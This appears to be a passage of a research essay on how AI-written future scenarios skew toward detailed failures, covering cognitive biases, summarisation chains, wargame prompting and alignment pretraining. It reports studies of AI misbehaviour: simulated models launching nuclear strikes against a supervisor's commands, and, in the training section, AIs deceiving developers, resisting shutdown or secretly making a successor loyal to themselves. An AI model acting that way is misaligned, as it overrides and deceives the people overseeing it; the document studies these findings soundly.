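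An analyst can reduce these problems by adding a favourable event for every harmful one, including uncertainties such as whether two countries sign a treaty, and raising the budget until new outcomes stop appearing. A person should write or at least check the event list. If a language model wrote it, any skew in the model would pass into the reference set, and the test could no longer detect it.

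## What lopsided scenarios do to plans

Detailed failures and vague successes matter to a planner only if they change a decision. Readers may think the detailed futures are more likely, their forecasts may shift, or the vague success may be left out of the summary that reaches the board. Researchers have tested some of these effects, mostly with texts that people wrote. Nobody appears to have compared the decisions of planners given a lopsided set of AI-written scenarios with those of planners given an evenly detailed set.

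### Imagined events seem more likely

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this habit the availability heuristic in *Availability*, which reports experiments with 877 participants. Things that came to mind easily tended to be more frequent, but other influences also made things easy to recall, which led to systematic errors.

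Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, applied the idea to the future in two experiments. In the first, 97 undergraduates imagined the result of the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning were more likely to predict that he would win than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In the second, people who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game than people who imagined a bad season, but their predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ. Some participants also had to explain the event they imagined, which made no further difference. A vivid picture may therefore be enough to make an event seem more likely, even if it doesn't show how the event would come about.

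Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983 that adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely. They had asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, about the year ahead. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion followed by a suspension and 0.14% for a suspension alone.

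A reader of the river city's flood scenario could make the same error. Suppose a storm has a 20% chance of overtopping the wall by 2040, the pumps have a 30% chance of failing if it does, and insurers have a 50% chance of withdrawing if both happen. The full story has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3%. Each added step makes the story easier to picture but lowers the chance that all of it happens.

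Describing disasters in more detail than successes could therefore make disasters seem more likely to readers, even if the model's own probabilities were unbiased. This is an inference, since the forecasters compared two versions of a bad event, not a detailed disaster with a vague success. The Budapest students also give reason for caution, because they easily pictured disasters with AI but still considered them improbable.

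### Forecasts made with a best case and a worst case

Planners often read a hopeful scenario and a gloomy one side by side, hoping each will correct the other. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested whether this works with 68 business students in a forecasting course. The students saw graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets over the past 20 weeks. They forecast demand for the next week, stated their confidence, and decided how many units of each product to make, up to 750 in total.

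One group saw only the graphs. A second group also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third read more strongly worded versions. The researchers had created the graphs by adding random noise to a constant demand of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Expected sales from production decisions (units) |
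|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

Students who read scenarios made worse forecasts and worse production decisions. Forecasting software that used only the graphs had an average error of 10.7. The scenarios didn't make students allow for a wider range of outcomes, although that is a common reason for using them. Almost everyone underestimated how much demand could vary. The students still rated the scenarios' usefulness above 4 out of 5.

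Goodwin and colleagues traced the larger errors to how students reacted to the last point on each graph. When demand had ended one unit above its average, students without scenarios forecast roughly 1.1 units too high, and those with scenarios about 1.5. After a low week, forecasts were too low, again more so with scenarios. The researchers infer from the forecasts that students relied on whichever scenario matched the latest movement and discounted the other, but they did not observe this directly.

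On average, the scenarios did not raise or lower forecasts, so the gloomy scenario did not simply outweigh the hopeful one. If the result carries over to planning, a board might take a flood scenario as confirmation if it meets just after a flood, but dismiss the same scenario after a good year.

The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage because the ones it used contained no useful information. In the published example, the pessimistic scenario describes a dispute with the maker of a key part. A real company might be wise to lower its forecast after such news, but in the experiment doing so could only add error. Scenarios are also meant to prepare people for several futures, whereas these students had to give a single number for the following week.

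The same example happens to fit the suspected pattern, with more specific detail in the pessimistic scenario. That scenario explains how the supplier dispute could interrupt production and how customers might react if they heard of it, while the optimistic one lists good features, good reviews and a favourable economy. The researchers meant the two to be roughly equal in length and did not vary their detail, so the results don't show whether the more specific story had more influence.

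A bad scenario can also change how people read a good one. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), participants forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming a given scenario would come true. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario made higher forecasts for the best case and lower ones for the worst, and were more confident in them. If the scenarios describe separate possible worlds, reading about one shouldn't change what a person expects in the other. A planner who shows a board both kinds may therefore lead it to exaggerate the difference between them.

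Other research suggests that readers may ignore gloomy scenarios. Goodwin and colleagues cite experiments by Newby-Clark and others, who found that people predicting how long a task would take focused on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones. If so, extra detail about failure might only offset readers' optimism. It is unknown which of these effects is stronger in a real planning office. According to *Why/when can scenarios be harmful for judgmental demand forecasts*, even the belief that scenarios help planners rests on circumstantial evidence.

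### What survives repeated summaries

Few board members read a full set of scenarios. One model may shorten them for a report, and another may turn the report into slides. Researchers study such sequences with transmission chains, in which each participant receives a text from the previous one and passes on a new version.

In 2023 Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran an early experiment of this kind with a version of ChatGPT, using stories from research on people. The model favoured negative over positive content, as people do. That would suggest that summaries are more likely to keep failures than successes, but later experiments with other models have had more mixed results.

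In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts, and used software to score how positive each version was. When the models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, the range of tones stayed much the same. When they had to continue a text or write something new inspired by it, the results were more positive. So a model that lightly edits a grim scenario will probably keep it grim, while one allowed to develop it may brighten it. They also compared two base models with their assistant versions and saw no clear shift in positivity, which is further evidence that post-training isn't the only source of a cheerful tone.

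In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tracked specific facts as well as tone. They ran Gemini 3 Flash in chains of 100 steps, asking it at each step to pass on the important parts. One starting text was an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries for $4.7 million. The article reported the council's vote, the completion date and the objections of a councilman who expected delays and overspending.

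On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 facts survived, and the text shrank from 195 words to about 50. The city's name always survived, the budget usually did, and dates did 35% of the time. Quotations, percentages, claims such as the councilman's objection to the timeline, and cautious phrases such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared within a few steps. No office would summarise a document 100 times, but most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and the cautious phrases often disappeared in the first one or two.

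These losses would affect both good and bad scenarios, though perhaps not equally. A good scenario often depends on an obstacle and how people overcame it, and objections were among the first details lost. In another chain, a balanced text about data privacy began with the point that every option had drawbacks. After 100 steps, only 59% of the versions still included that point.

A vague success may also lose more detail when it appears beside stronger material. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave the model texts with four arguments about a public dispute, two that people tend to find persuasive and two that people usually find weaker. An environmental argument for denser housing kept 34% of its key ideas when it appeared alone but only 14% when it appeared with the others. A summary of four gripping failures and one vague success might likewise leave out much of the success, although persuasiveness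 is not the same as detail.

The results for emotion don't show a simple preference for bad news. The starting texts were posts about a change of job, each written to express one emotion. The original emotion was still the main one in 96% of anxious posts and 94% of angry ones, but only 32% of hopeful ones. However, most of the hopeful posts had become joyful, so they were no less positive. Posts expressing disgust usually ended up hopeful or anxious.

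The last step changed some posts more than the previous hundred steps had. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to prepare the final version for a human reader, the share of anxious posts that remained mainly anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and most of the others became hopeful. An AI summary for a board might therefore soften a warning that earlier summaries had kept. However, the posts were personal messages, and a model might treat a flood scenario differently.

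Readers may not notice what was lost. In follow-up experiments, people rated texts that had been through the chain as more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts from those texts than from the originals.

### AI in planning exercises

In practice, people question an AI's text, edit it and argue about it before they decide anything. Two studies of this process measured what AI added to people's thinking, but neither tested whether the AI treated good and bad outcomes differently.

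In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people with business strategy experience watched two videos from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. One was for a water filter bottle that later succeeded, and the other for a charging and storage product that failed. Participants listed the pros and cons of each start-up and chose the one they expected to do better. Some had help from a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes per start-up.

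Among participants without a time limit, those with the chatbot covered an average of 9.4 categories, such as costs or marketing, across the two start-ups, compared with 4.1 for those without it. But the chatbot's users listed fewer points within each category, 1.6 compared with 2.4. They also felt less ownership of their lists and remembered less of what they had written themselves. They picked the successful start-up 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

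Part of the gain in breadth came from the instructions. The researchers told the chatbot to sort its points into ten categories, the same ten they later used to measure breadth. They also told it to give exactly ten pros and ten cons, each no longer than 145 characters, so any tendency to write more about failure would not have shown up in the results.

A planner could still use AI to collect a much longer and more varied list of reasons for failure and success without getting any better at predicting which will happen. AI might help more under time pressure, since users with a time limit made significantly better choices when the researchers repeated the test with two other start-ups.

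*Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a one-day planning exercise in which ten managers from a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden, discussed the future of recycling. Working in two groups, they chose a direction for each of several trends, such as whether energy would be cheap or expensive. A facilitator gave the choices to ChatGPT, which wrote a scenario for each group, and the managers then discussed what their company should do.

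The scenarios shared several inputs: complex products, digital tracking that worked for most of them, and people recycling as much as possible. ChatGPT used these to describe a success in one scenario and a struggle in the other. In "EU's most sustainable circular city", tracking lets people monitor the whole recycling chain more efficiently. In "Tough match", tracking can't make up for the complexity of the products, and recycling becomes less efficient. The second scenario did have less favourable inputs, including volatile electricity prices, but nobody had specified that coordination would break down.

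The two texts are about equally detailed. Each has roughly six causal links, such as the one between complicated sorting and inefficient recycling. These links connect general trends, and neither text names a person, a company or an event on the way to 2045.

The managers nevertheless drew practical conclusions from both scenarios. After reading the hopeful one, they discussed selling more recovered materials and relying less on burning waste. After reading the darker one, they considered taking a stronger lead among the organisations they worked with. Each group had answered prepared questions about the capabilities the company would need, so the managers supplied some of the steps that the scenarios lacked.

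ChatGPT also treated at least one trend as good when some managers considered it bad, which started a useful argument. The people making a plan have to agree on what counts as success before anyone can judge whether a set of scenarios is lopsided.

Six of the ten managers answered a later survey. They tended to agree that ChatGPT had added value and that helping to create a scenario gave them a sense of ownership. Persson and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without AI, so the workshop itself may explain these answers.

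### The case for planning around failure

A model that writes more failure scenarios than success scenarios could be giving planners what they want, because some losses can't be undone. A company can try again after missing an opportunity but not after going bankrupt.

Suppose a ferry company can choose between a plan that earns €10 million every year without serious risk and one that earns €12 million but carries a 2% chance each year of a disaster that closes the company for good. In the first year, the risky plan earns more on average, at 0.98 × €12 million = €11.8 million. But over 30 years, the company has only a 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55% chance of surviving with the risky plan, and its expected total is about €267 million, compared with €300 million for the safe one. A planner who considered only ordinary years would choose the risky plan.

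Imagining failure can also reveal weak points while they are still easy to fix. In a common exercise, often called a premortem, a team assumes its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. The start-up researchers cite work by Peterson and Wu suggesting that people predict strategic outcomes better when they anticipate "things that can go wrong". Optimistic teams may need this exercise most, if they tend to disregard gloomy scenarios.

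Detail is useful here too, because readers can work out what to repair from a story in which water reaches an electrical substation, but not from "the port floods."

These arguments justify asking for many failure scenarios and writing them carefully, but they don't justify leaving the success scenario vague, because improving the bad scenarios doesn't require shortening the good one. A planning office can decide how many scenarios of each kind it needs and still hold all of them to the same standard of explanation.

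### What a described success adds

A plan needs a goal and steps towards it, and a list of dangers includes neither. An organisation could avoid most of the failures on its list by starting nothing new. It also can't tell from the list which precautions are worth their cost, because that depends on what else it wants to spend the money on.

Writing out a success is another way to look for weak points. When Shell's planners wrote their three-miracles scenario, they saw how much would have to go right. If a model describes each failure in ten steps and the success in two, the planner has tested the assumptions behind the success much less thoroughly than those behind the failures.

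Some lost opportunities are also permanent. A city can sell a piece of land only once, and a rival that builds the region's only rail terminal may keep the traffic for decades. Good futures show which opportunities have a deadline, so concern about irreversible loss is a reason to examine them too.

### A port authority with four failures and one success

Suppose a port authority has €150 million to invest by 2035. It asks a model for five scenarios of the port in 2045 and gets four detailed failures and one vague success.

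In the first failure, a storm floods a substation in November 2037 and closes the main terminal for seven weeks. In the second, hackers disable the crane controls, and nobody can operate the cranes by hand. In the third, trucks queue for hours at the only gate until the largest shipping line moves to a rival port. In the fourth, the dredging contractor goes bankrupt, the channel silts up and large ships stop coming. The success reads, "Through innovation and partnership, the port becomes a thriving green gateway."

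The board matches an investment to each problem it can identify:

| Investment | Cost (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Higher quay wall and raised substation | 90 |
| Manual backup for the cranes | 15 |
| Second gate for trucks | 25 |
| The port's own dredger | 20 |

These purchases are all sensible, and they use up the budget. Nobody proposes anything for the green gateway because the scenario doesn't describe what the port would have to build.

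A planner then rewrites the success scenario by starting in 2045 and working backwards. Four in ten containers now leave by rail, truck traffic past a nearby school has halved, and two new factories employ 1,500 people. The factories' owners chose the site in 2034 because a rail terminal was about to open. The terminal stands on a disused freight yard that the city had intended to sell for housing in 2029. The council gave up the yard only after the port offered another plot for the homes, and a national fund paid half the construction cost.

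The board can now see a decision that appeared in none of the failures. For €4 million, it could buy an option on the yard, the right to purchase the land later at an agreed price. It could find the money by leasing a dredger for a few years instead of buying one. If the board waits until the wall is finished, the yard will be gone. The rail terminal would also take trucks off the road, so it might prevent the third failure and reduce the need for a second gate.

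The option doesn't commit the port to the terminal. The planner still has to ask whether the factories would come, and the dates and jobs in the new scenario are no more certain than those in the flood story. Before reading either scenario, the board members could write down how likely they think a major flood and a successful rail link are, using records from similar ports where possible. They could then compare these estimates with the ones they make after reading.

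The planner should also check the summary that goes to the board. It could easily keep "rail terminal" and "1,500 jobs" but omit the 2029 sale and the council's objection, which make the decision urgent and difficult.

Describing the success in detail might also show that it is a bad investment. If the council refuses to give up the yard and no other site has room for a terminal, the port can keep its €4 million and look for a different goal. The board would have found no reason to drop the idea in the original sentence about a thriving green gateway.

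## Changing the prompt and the sampling settings

The port's planner had to rewrite the vague success scenario by hand. It would take less work to get a better draft from the model by changing the prompt or a setting such as temperature. In one wargame, changes like these cut escalation by up to 57%, but nobody appears to have tested whether they also make good scenarios more detailed.

### A calmer wargame

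In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a simplified version of Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' game with eight invented nations. They used only the neutral starting situation, leaving out the versions that open with an invasion or a cyberattack. One small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, played every nation. Actions scored from −2, for moves such as starting peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation.

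The experiments covered two lower temperatures and three additions to the prompt. The context prompt was a summary, in about 50 words, of a RAND review of research on escalation. It reminded the model, for example, that adversaries may misinterpret its actions. The two reflection prompts made the model write down private thoughts before it acted. In the planning version, it had to consider how to pursue its objectives without provoking unwanted responses, and in the de-escalation version, "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk".

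The table gives average scores per nation over ten runs of each condition. Elbaum and Panter published final-day scores for three of the six.

| Condition | Average score | Change from baseline | Final-day score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (original prompt, temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | | 11.1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% | |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% | 6.7 |
| Context prompt | about 5.9 | −8% | |
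| Planning prompt | 4.61 | −28% | |
| De-escalation prompt | 2.76 | −57% | 6.5 |

The de-escalation prompt worked best, but it was less effective at the end of the game than on average. It lowered the final day's score by about 41%, but that score was still more than twice the average under the same prompt. The nations still escalated, though less, and the benefit might have shrunk further in a longer game.

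At baseline, each nation took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per run. Across eight nations and ten runs, that is about six nuclear actions out of more than 2,500 actions of all kinds. The de-escalation prompt reduced the number to zero. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since one or two bad runs could have produced all six.

### Why a lower temperature helped

Because a lower temperature strengthens a model's existing leaning, it calms a model only if calm moves were already the most likely ones. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to a calm move, 25% to a show of force and 5% to an attack. At a temperature of 0.5, those chances become about 88%, 11% and 0.5%. But a model that gives an attack 60% and a calm move 40% would attack 69% of the time at the lower setting. (The software applies temperature to each token, not to whole moves, so these figures are a simplification.)

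Mistral's violent moves were probably rare. A single one can also provoke the other seven nations, so removing a few may have reduced escalation throughout the game. A planner shouldn't expect the same effect from a model that usually escalates.

A low temperature doesn't make a model's advice dependable either. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models for free-form advice to an American president in a crisis with China. At a temperature of 1.0, GPT-4 recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer in one answer and spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences in another. Answers became more alike as the temperature fell, but they still differed in substance at 0.2. Even at zero, replacing words in the prompt with synonyms changed the advice about as much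 as a temperature of 0.2 did. Two officers who describe the same crisis in different words may therefore get different recommendations, even if each gets consistent answers when repeating the question.

### How far the result carries

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence comes from one small model and one starting situation. They defend their choice of model, Mistral-7B, as a "hard test" because it is much smaller than the models in the original game and has had less training to avoid harmful output. They argue that if simple measures can make this model less aggressive, the same measures should also work on better ones.

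That reply is only partly convincing. In CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, a Mistral model was among those that chose to reduce conflict, along with Claude and GPT, although it may not have been the version that Elbaum and Panter used. Theirs was the "Instruct" version, which its developers trained to follow instructions. Even if it is a hard test of restraint, it isn't a hard test of whether a model will do what a prompt asks.

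Larger models also differ in how they respond to prompt changes. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to their crisis questions saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes in three of the eight models. The added sentences work in the opposite direction from Elbaum and Panter's, but the result suggests that a prompt tested on one model needs to be tested again on others.

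Another objection is that a model told to think about de-escalation may de-escalate only because it is following the prompt. The scores are consistent with this. Information about escalation lowered them by 8%, while an instruction to think about calming moves lowered them by 57%. Researchers could check by having the model write equally long reflections on an unrelated subject, such as trade, and on how to apply pressure. If the trade reflection also makes the game less violent, reflecting helps by itself. If the reflection on pressure makes the game more violent, the model is mostly following the prompt.

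Elbaum and Panter would not see obedience as a failure. They write that "not all escalation is undesirable" and that the aim is to match the model's output to the user's needs. But users cannot rely on models to obey. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and others tested 12 models in simulations and found some that launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands.

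So the reply works for an officer who wants a list of restrained options, but not for one who wants to know what an adversary might do. A simulated adversary told to stay calm is no evidence of how the real one would act. Elbaum and Panter seem aware of this, since they recommend giving each simulated nation background documents that match its real counterpart's doctrine.

They also acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A nation that gave in to every demand could score as well as one that negotiated a good settlement. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, which is that users can make a model more restrained with almost no effort. Nobody yet knows whether the model's decisions are better as a result.

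### Asking for a better success story

For written scenarios, the simplest change is to request the good case separately. A planner who does this will get a success, whereas asking for "five scenarios" leaves the mix of good and bad to the model. The success may still be vague. When Lantta asked for "preferable" futures, the models wrote hopeful ones but mostly didn't explain how they came about. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether a model writes a fuller success in a separate conversation than in one that also covers disasters. An office could test this in an afternoon by trying both and counting the causal steps in each success.

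Another option is to start from the good outcome and work backwards, as the port's planner did. The nearest test, *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024), used planning puzzles with a fixed start and goal. It found that language models consistently planned worse when they worked backwards. Results improved when the model swapped the start and goal, then planned forwards through the reversed problem. Generating plans from both directions and having the model check them raised success rates by 4 to 24% over forward planning alone.

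Unlike a puzzle, a scenario has no correct solution, so these figures are weak evidence of how detailed a backward scenario would be. They do suggest that a model writing a story backwards from 2040 should also retell it forwards and fix any step that couldn't have followed from the one before it.

The prompt can also require a scenario to include actors, obstacles and costs. Nobody appears to have tested this, although it resembles how Abdelwahed and colleagues build scenarios from events with stated requirements. They argue that stories by language models read smoothly but are often inconsistent. Asking what had to be true before each step would at least make inconsistencies easier to find.

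For the river city, a prompt that combines these ideas might read:

> It is 2040, and most residents of this city live much better than they did in 2026. Work backwards to today. For each step, say who acted and why, what it cost and who paid, what nearly prevented it, and what had to be true beforehand. Then retell the story forwards and correct any step that couldn't have followed from the one before.

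To keep the comparison fair, the planner should use the same prompt for the bad scenario, with "worse" in place of "better". If both stories gain the same number of steps, the good one becomes more useful, but the difference in detail remains.

The model may also fill in the required items with stock phrases, such as "some residents objected to the cost, but the council reassured them". Follow-up questions, such as what the council offered and which residents still voted against it, would show whether the model can supply specifics.

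### Several futures at once

A planner can also ask for several distinct futures, each with a probability. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of request on stories, poems, jokes and simulated dialogue. The prompt asks for five answers, each with a probability, and one version asks only for answers with a probability below 10%.

They developed it to counter a side effect of post-training. People who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, where "typical" means that a base model gives it a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues show what follows when developers train a model on such ratings. Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power

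γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is how firmly the training keeps the model close to its base version. Since γ is greater than 1, the training has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. Suppose a base model ends 60% of its stories about a city with a flood and 40% with a recovery, and raters like both equally. If γ is 3, the assistant will end 77% of its stories with the flood. Post-training could therefore turn a slight tendency into a strong one even if no rater cared how the stories ended.

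In creative writing, asking for five answers with probabilities produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. People rated pairs of stories on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average was 2.74 with the ordinary prompt, 2.76 with a request for a plain list and 3.06 with a request for answers with probabilities. For jokes, the plain list achieved nearly all of the improvement, averaging 2.93 compared with 3.01 for answers with probabilities.

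*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), however, found that the method did no better, and sometimes worse, than asking for all the answers at once. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions with many correct answers, it covered about 93% of the correct ones with the plain request and 87% when also asked for probabilities.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with a different prompt: they showed each model the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible. The new stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled stories by people. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' findings, because a prompt can make a model's stories more varied while leaving them far less varied than those of a group of human authors.

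Models seem to give more varied answers when the prompt specifies what should differ. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, counted how many of five answers to a creative request were meaningfully different. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.47 when it answered the same prompt repeatedly, 3.05 when asked for five answers reflecting diverse values, and 4.20 when the prompt listed elements to vary, such as theme and structure. For scenarios, the list could include who acts first, what the decisive event is and who pays.

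None of these experiments used foresight scenarios or checked whether the varied answers included both good and bad outcomes. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the model continued a story that began "Without a goodbye". The ordinary prompt produced three stories about the same woman vanishing. The new prompt produced stories about a friend who announces by email that they are moving away, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses at work. These plots vary much more, but all three are about loss, which the opening words suggest. A planner who asks for five futures could likewise get five different disasters, so the prompt should also say how many must be good.

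When Zhang and colleagues asked for American states with a probability for each, the stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. A "20%" beside a flood scenario may likewise reflect how often people write about floods, so the city's flood records are a better guide to the risk.

### What a low temperature costs

The lower temperature that calmed Mistral's writing also made it less varied. Jain and colleagues tested the same version of the model and found an average of 2.51 meaningfully different answers out of five at a temperature of 1.0, 2.00 at 0.5 and 1.53 at zero. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o's product ideas were clearly more varied at 1.0 than at zero, but barely more varied at 0.5 than at zero. Lowering the temperature moderately may therefore remove most of the variety that a higher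 temperature adds.

This matters most to someone looking for rare dangers. In the earlier example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the chance of an attack from 5% to about 0.5%. If those were the chances per run, 50 runs would include at least one attack 92% of the time at the higher setting but only about 22% of the time at the lower one. A planner using the lower setting might never learn how an attack could begin. *What Will Happen Next* (2026) describes a generator of emergency scenarios that relies on a higher temperature to make its storylines diverge.

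Raising the temperature doesn't reliably make a model's writing more varied. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) found that higher temperatures made stories only slightly more novel and were more strongly linked to incoherence than to novelty. According to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o's output gained little variety between temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5, and was often garbled at 2.0.

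In some assistants, the temperature setting hardly matters or doesn't exist. Thennal D K and Hatzel varied it in three versions of OLMo, a small open model. It clearly affected the version trained only on example answers but had little effect on the two also trained on preferences between answers. GPT-5.6 Sol has no temperature setting.

Two other methods avoid choosing one temperature for the whole text. *Intent Factored Generation* first has the model produce keywords or a short summary at a higher temperature, then write the full answer from them. A planning office could generate 20 one-line outlines this way, pick five that differ in their decisive event, and have the model develop each one. *SimpleStrat* divides the possible answers into groups and draws from each, which is called stratified sampling. In creative writing, it achieved about as much variety at a temperature of 0 as at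 1.

A user has to compare several drafts to notice a loss of variety, because each may read well by itself. The office could run the same prompt ten times at each setting and count the different decisive events, as in the proposed test of detail. A drop from six to two would mean that the lower setting narrowed the range. Recurring names and near-identical opening sentences are warning signs that are quicker to spot.

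### Optimism that hides dangers

A prompt that insists on success can make the model too optimistic. It may leave out the sinking ground under the river city, for example, instead of explaining how the city copes with it. The result could score higher than the original draft on counts of dates, named people and steps, yet be less useful as a warning. Similarly, the de-escalation prompt may lead the model to play down signs that an opponent is about to attack.

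The wording of the prompt plausibly matters, though this hasn't been tested. A model told to "be optimistic" can create an optimistic mood just by leaving out bad news. If it is told to "explain how most residents come to live markedly better despite the sinking ground", it has to come up with a way for that to happen.

Before asking for the good scenario, users can list the main hazards from local records or the bad scenarios. They can then spot missing dangers by checking what happens to each hazard in the good scenario. Suppose the list for the river city contains sinking ground, an ageing pumping station and a council close to its borrowing limit. In the good scenario, a national grant pays for new pumps and the council raises the wall every ten years as the ground sinks, but the borrowing limit never comes up. The planner should then ask how the council pays for its share of the wall.

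The planner can also ask for the chance of a major flood by 2040 in two new conversations that contain the same facts about the city, with the optimistic instruction in only one of them. A single pair of answers could differ by chance, so the planner should repeat each version several times and compare the averages. If the average estimate drops from 30% to 15% with the instruction, the change came from the tone of the prompt, and the flood risk is the same.

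The equivalent check for a wargame is to script an opponent that attacks no matter what the other side does. A model prompted to show restraint should still report the attack, protect its side's people and identify which of its aims are now at risk. If it keeps proposing talks and never mentions the attack, the prompt has suppressed the warning as well as the escalation.

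## Changing the training data

Developers could change the text a model learns from so that it describes good scenarios in more detail for every user, not only for those who write better prompts. In the closest experiment so far, researchers added documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training text. On multiple-choice questions, the model then chose the misbehaving option much less often. Nobody appears to have tried adding detailed descriptions of good futures.

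### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Language models learn about AI from what people write about it, including science fiction and research on how AI could go wrong. A model told that it is an AI assistant might therefore act like the AIs in that text. If those AIs mostly misbehave, the model may too, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

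In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens of mostly general web text. The first model's text was unfiltered. For the second, the researchers removed documents that mentioned, for example, "HAL 9000" or large language models, or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". For the third, they added invented documents in which AIs behaved badly to the unfiltered text, and for the fourth, they added ones in which AIs behaved well. The invented documents made up about 1% of the total.

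To make the documents, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 turn essays, podcast transcripts and other writing about AI risk into 2,671 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

For each question, other models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the good choice, and about as many in which it makes the bad one. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. Each explained why the AI chose one action and rejected the other.

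The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. A model that guessed at random would score 50%. To see whether the effect carried over to new situations, Tice and colleagues also used 1,503 textbook-based questions for which they had made no documents.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
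|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding documents about good behaviour lowered the score far more than removing text about AI did. But the unfiltered model's 45% is close to what guessing would produce, so it may have had no strong leaning either way. It may have had little idea what an AI assistant is expected to do until the documents taught it. The textbook questions are also a fairly easy test of whether the effect carries over, because the same model wrote them in the same format and about similar dangers.

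### How much survived post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The last column of the table gives their scores when the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about good behaviour scored 9%, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data. Without that instruction, the scores were 13% and 35%.

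Most of the benefit therefore remained, although a model can also get a low score without being trained on these documents. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size, did so, scoring 8% with the same instruction.

The model trained on documents about bad behaviour scored 21% after post-training, which was better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added such documents only in the last 1% of training, the score after post-training was 43%, so the timing seems to matter. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

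Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of training used about a tenth as many and also led to a score of 9% after post-training. A developer could therefore try this on an existing base model without training a new one from scratch.

The effect was also narrow. The documents barely changed traits such as extraversion and agreeableness, and average scores on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The documents also didn't protect the models from later harmful training, and all four became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained the finished models on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

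### From choosing an action to writing a future

These scores measure which of two actions a model picks when told it is an AI, not how well it writes about good futures. A model could pick the aligned action every time and still write only that "investment and cooperation" saved the river city. The documents were also about how AIs behave, while most planners want to know how people's lives come to improve.

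A direct test would add detailed positive scenarios to a model's training data and measure how detailed the scenarios it then writes are. Kozachek's 2023 study included a fine-tuned (further trained) version of GPT-3, but its scenarios were only about a sentence long.

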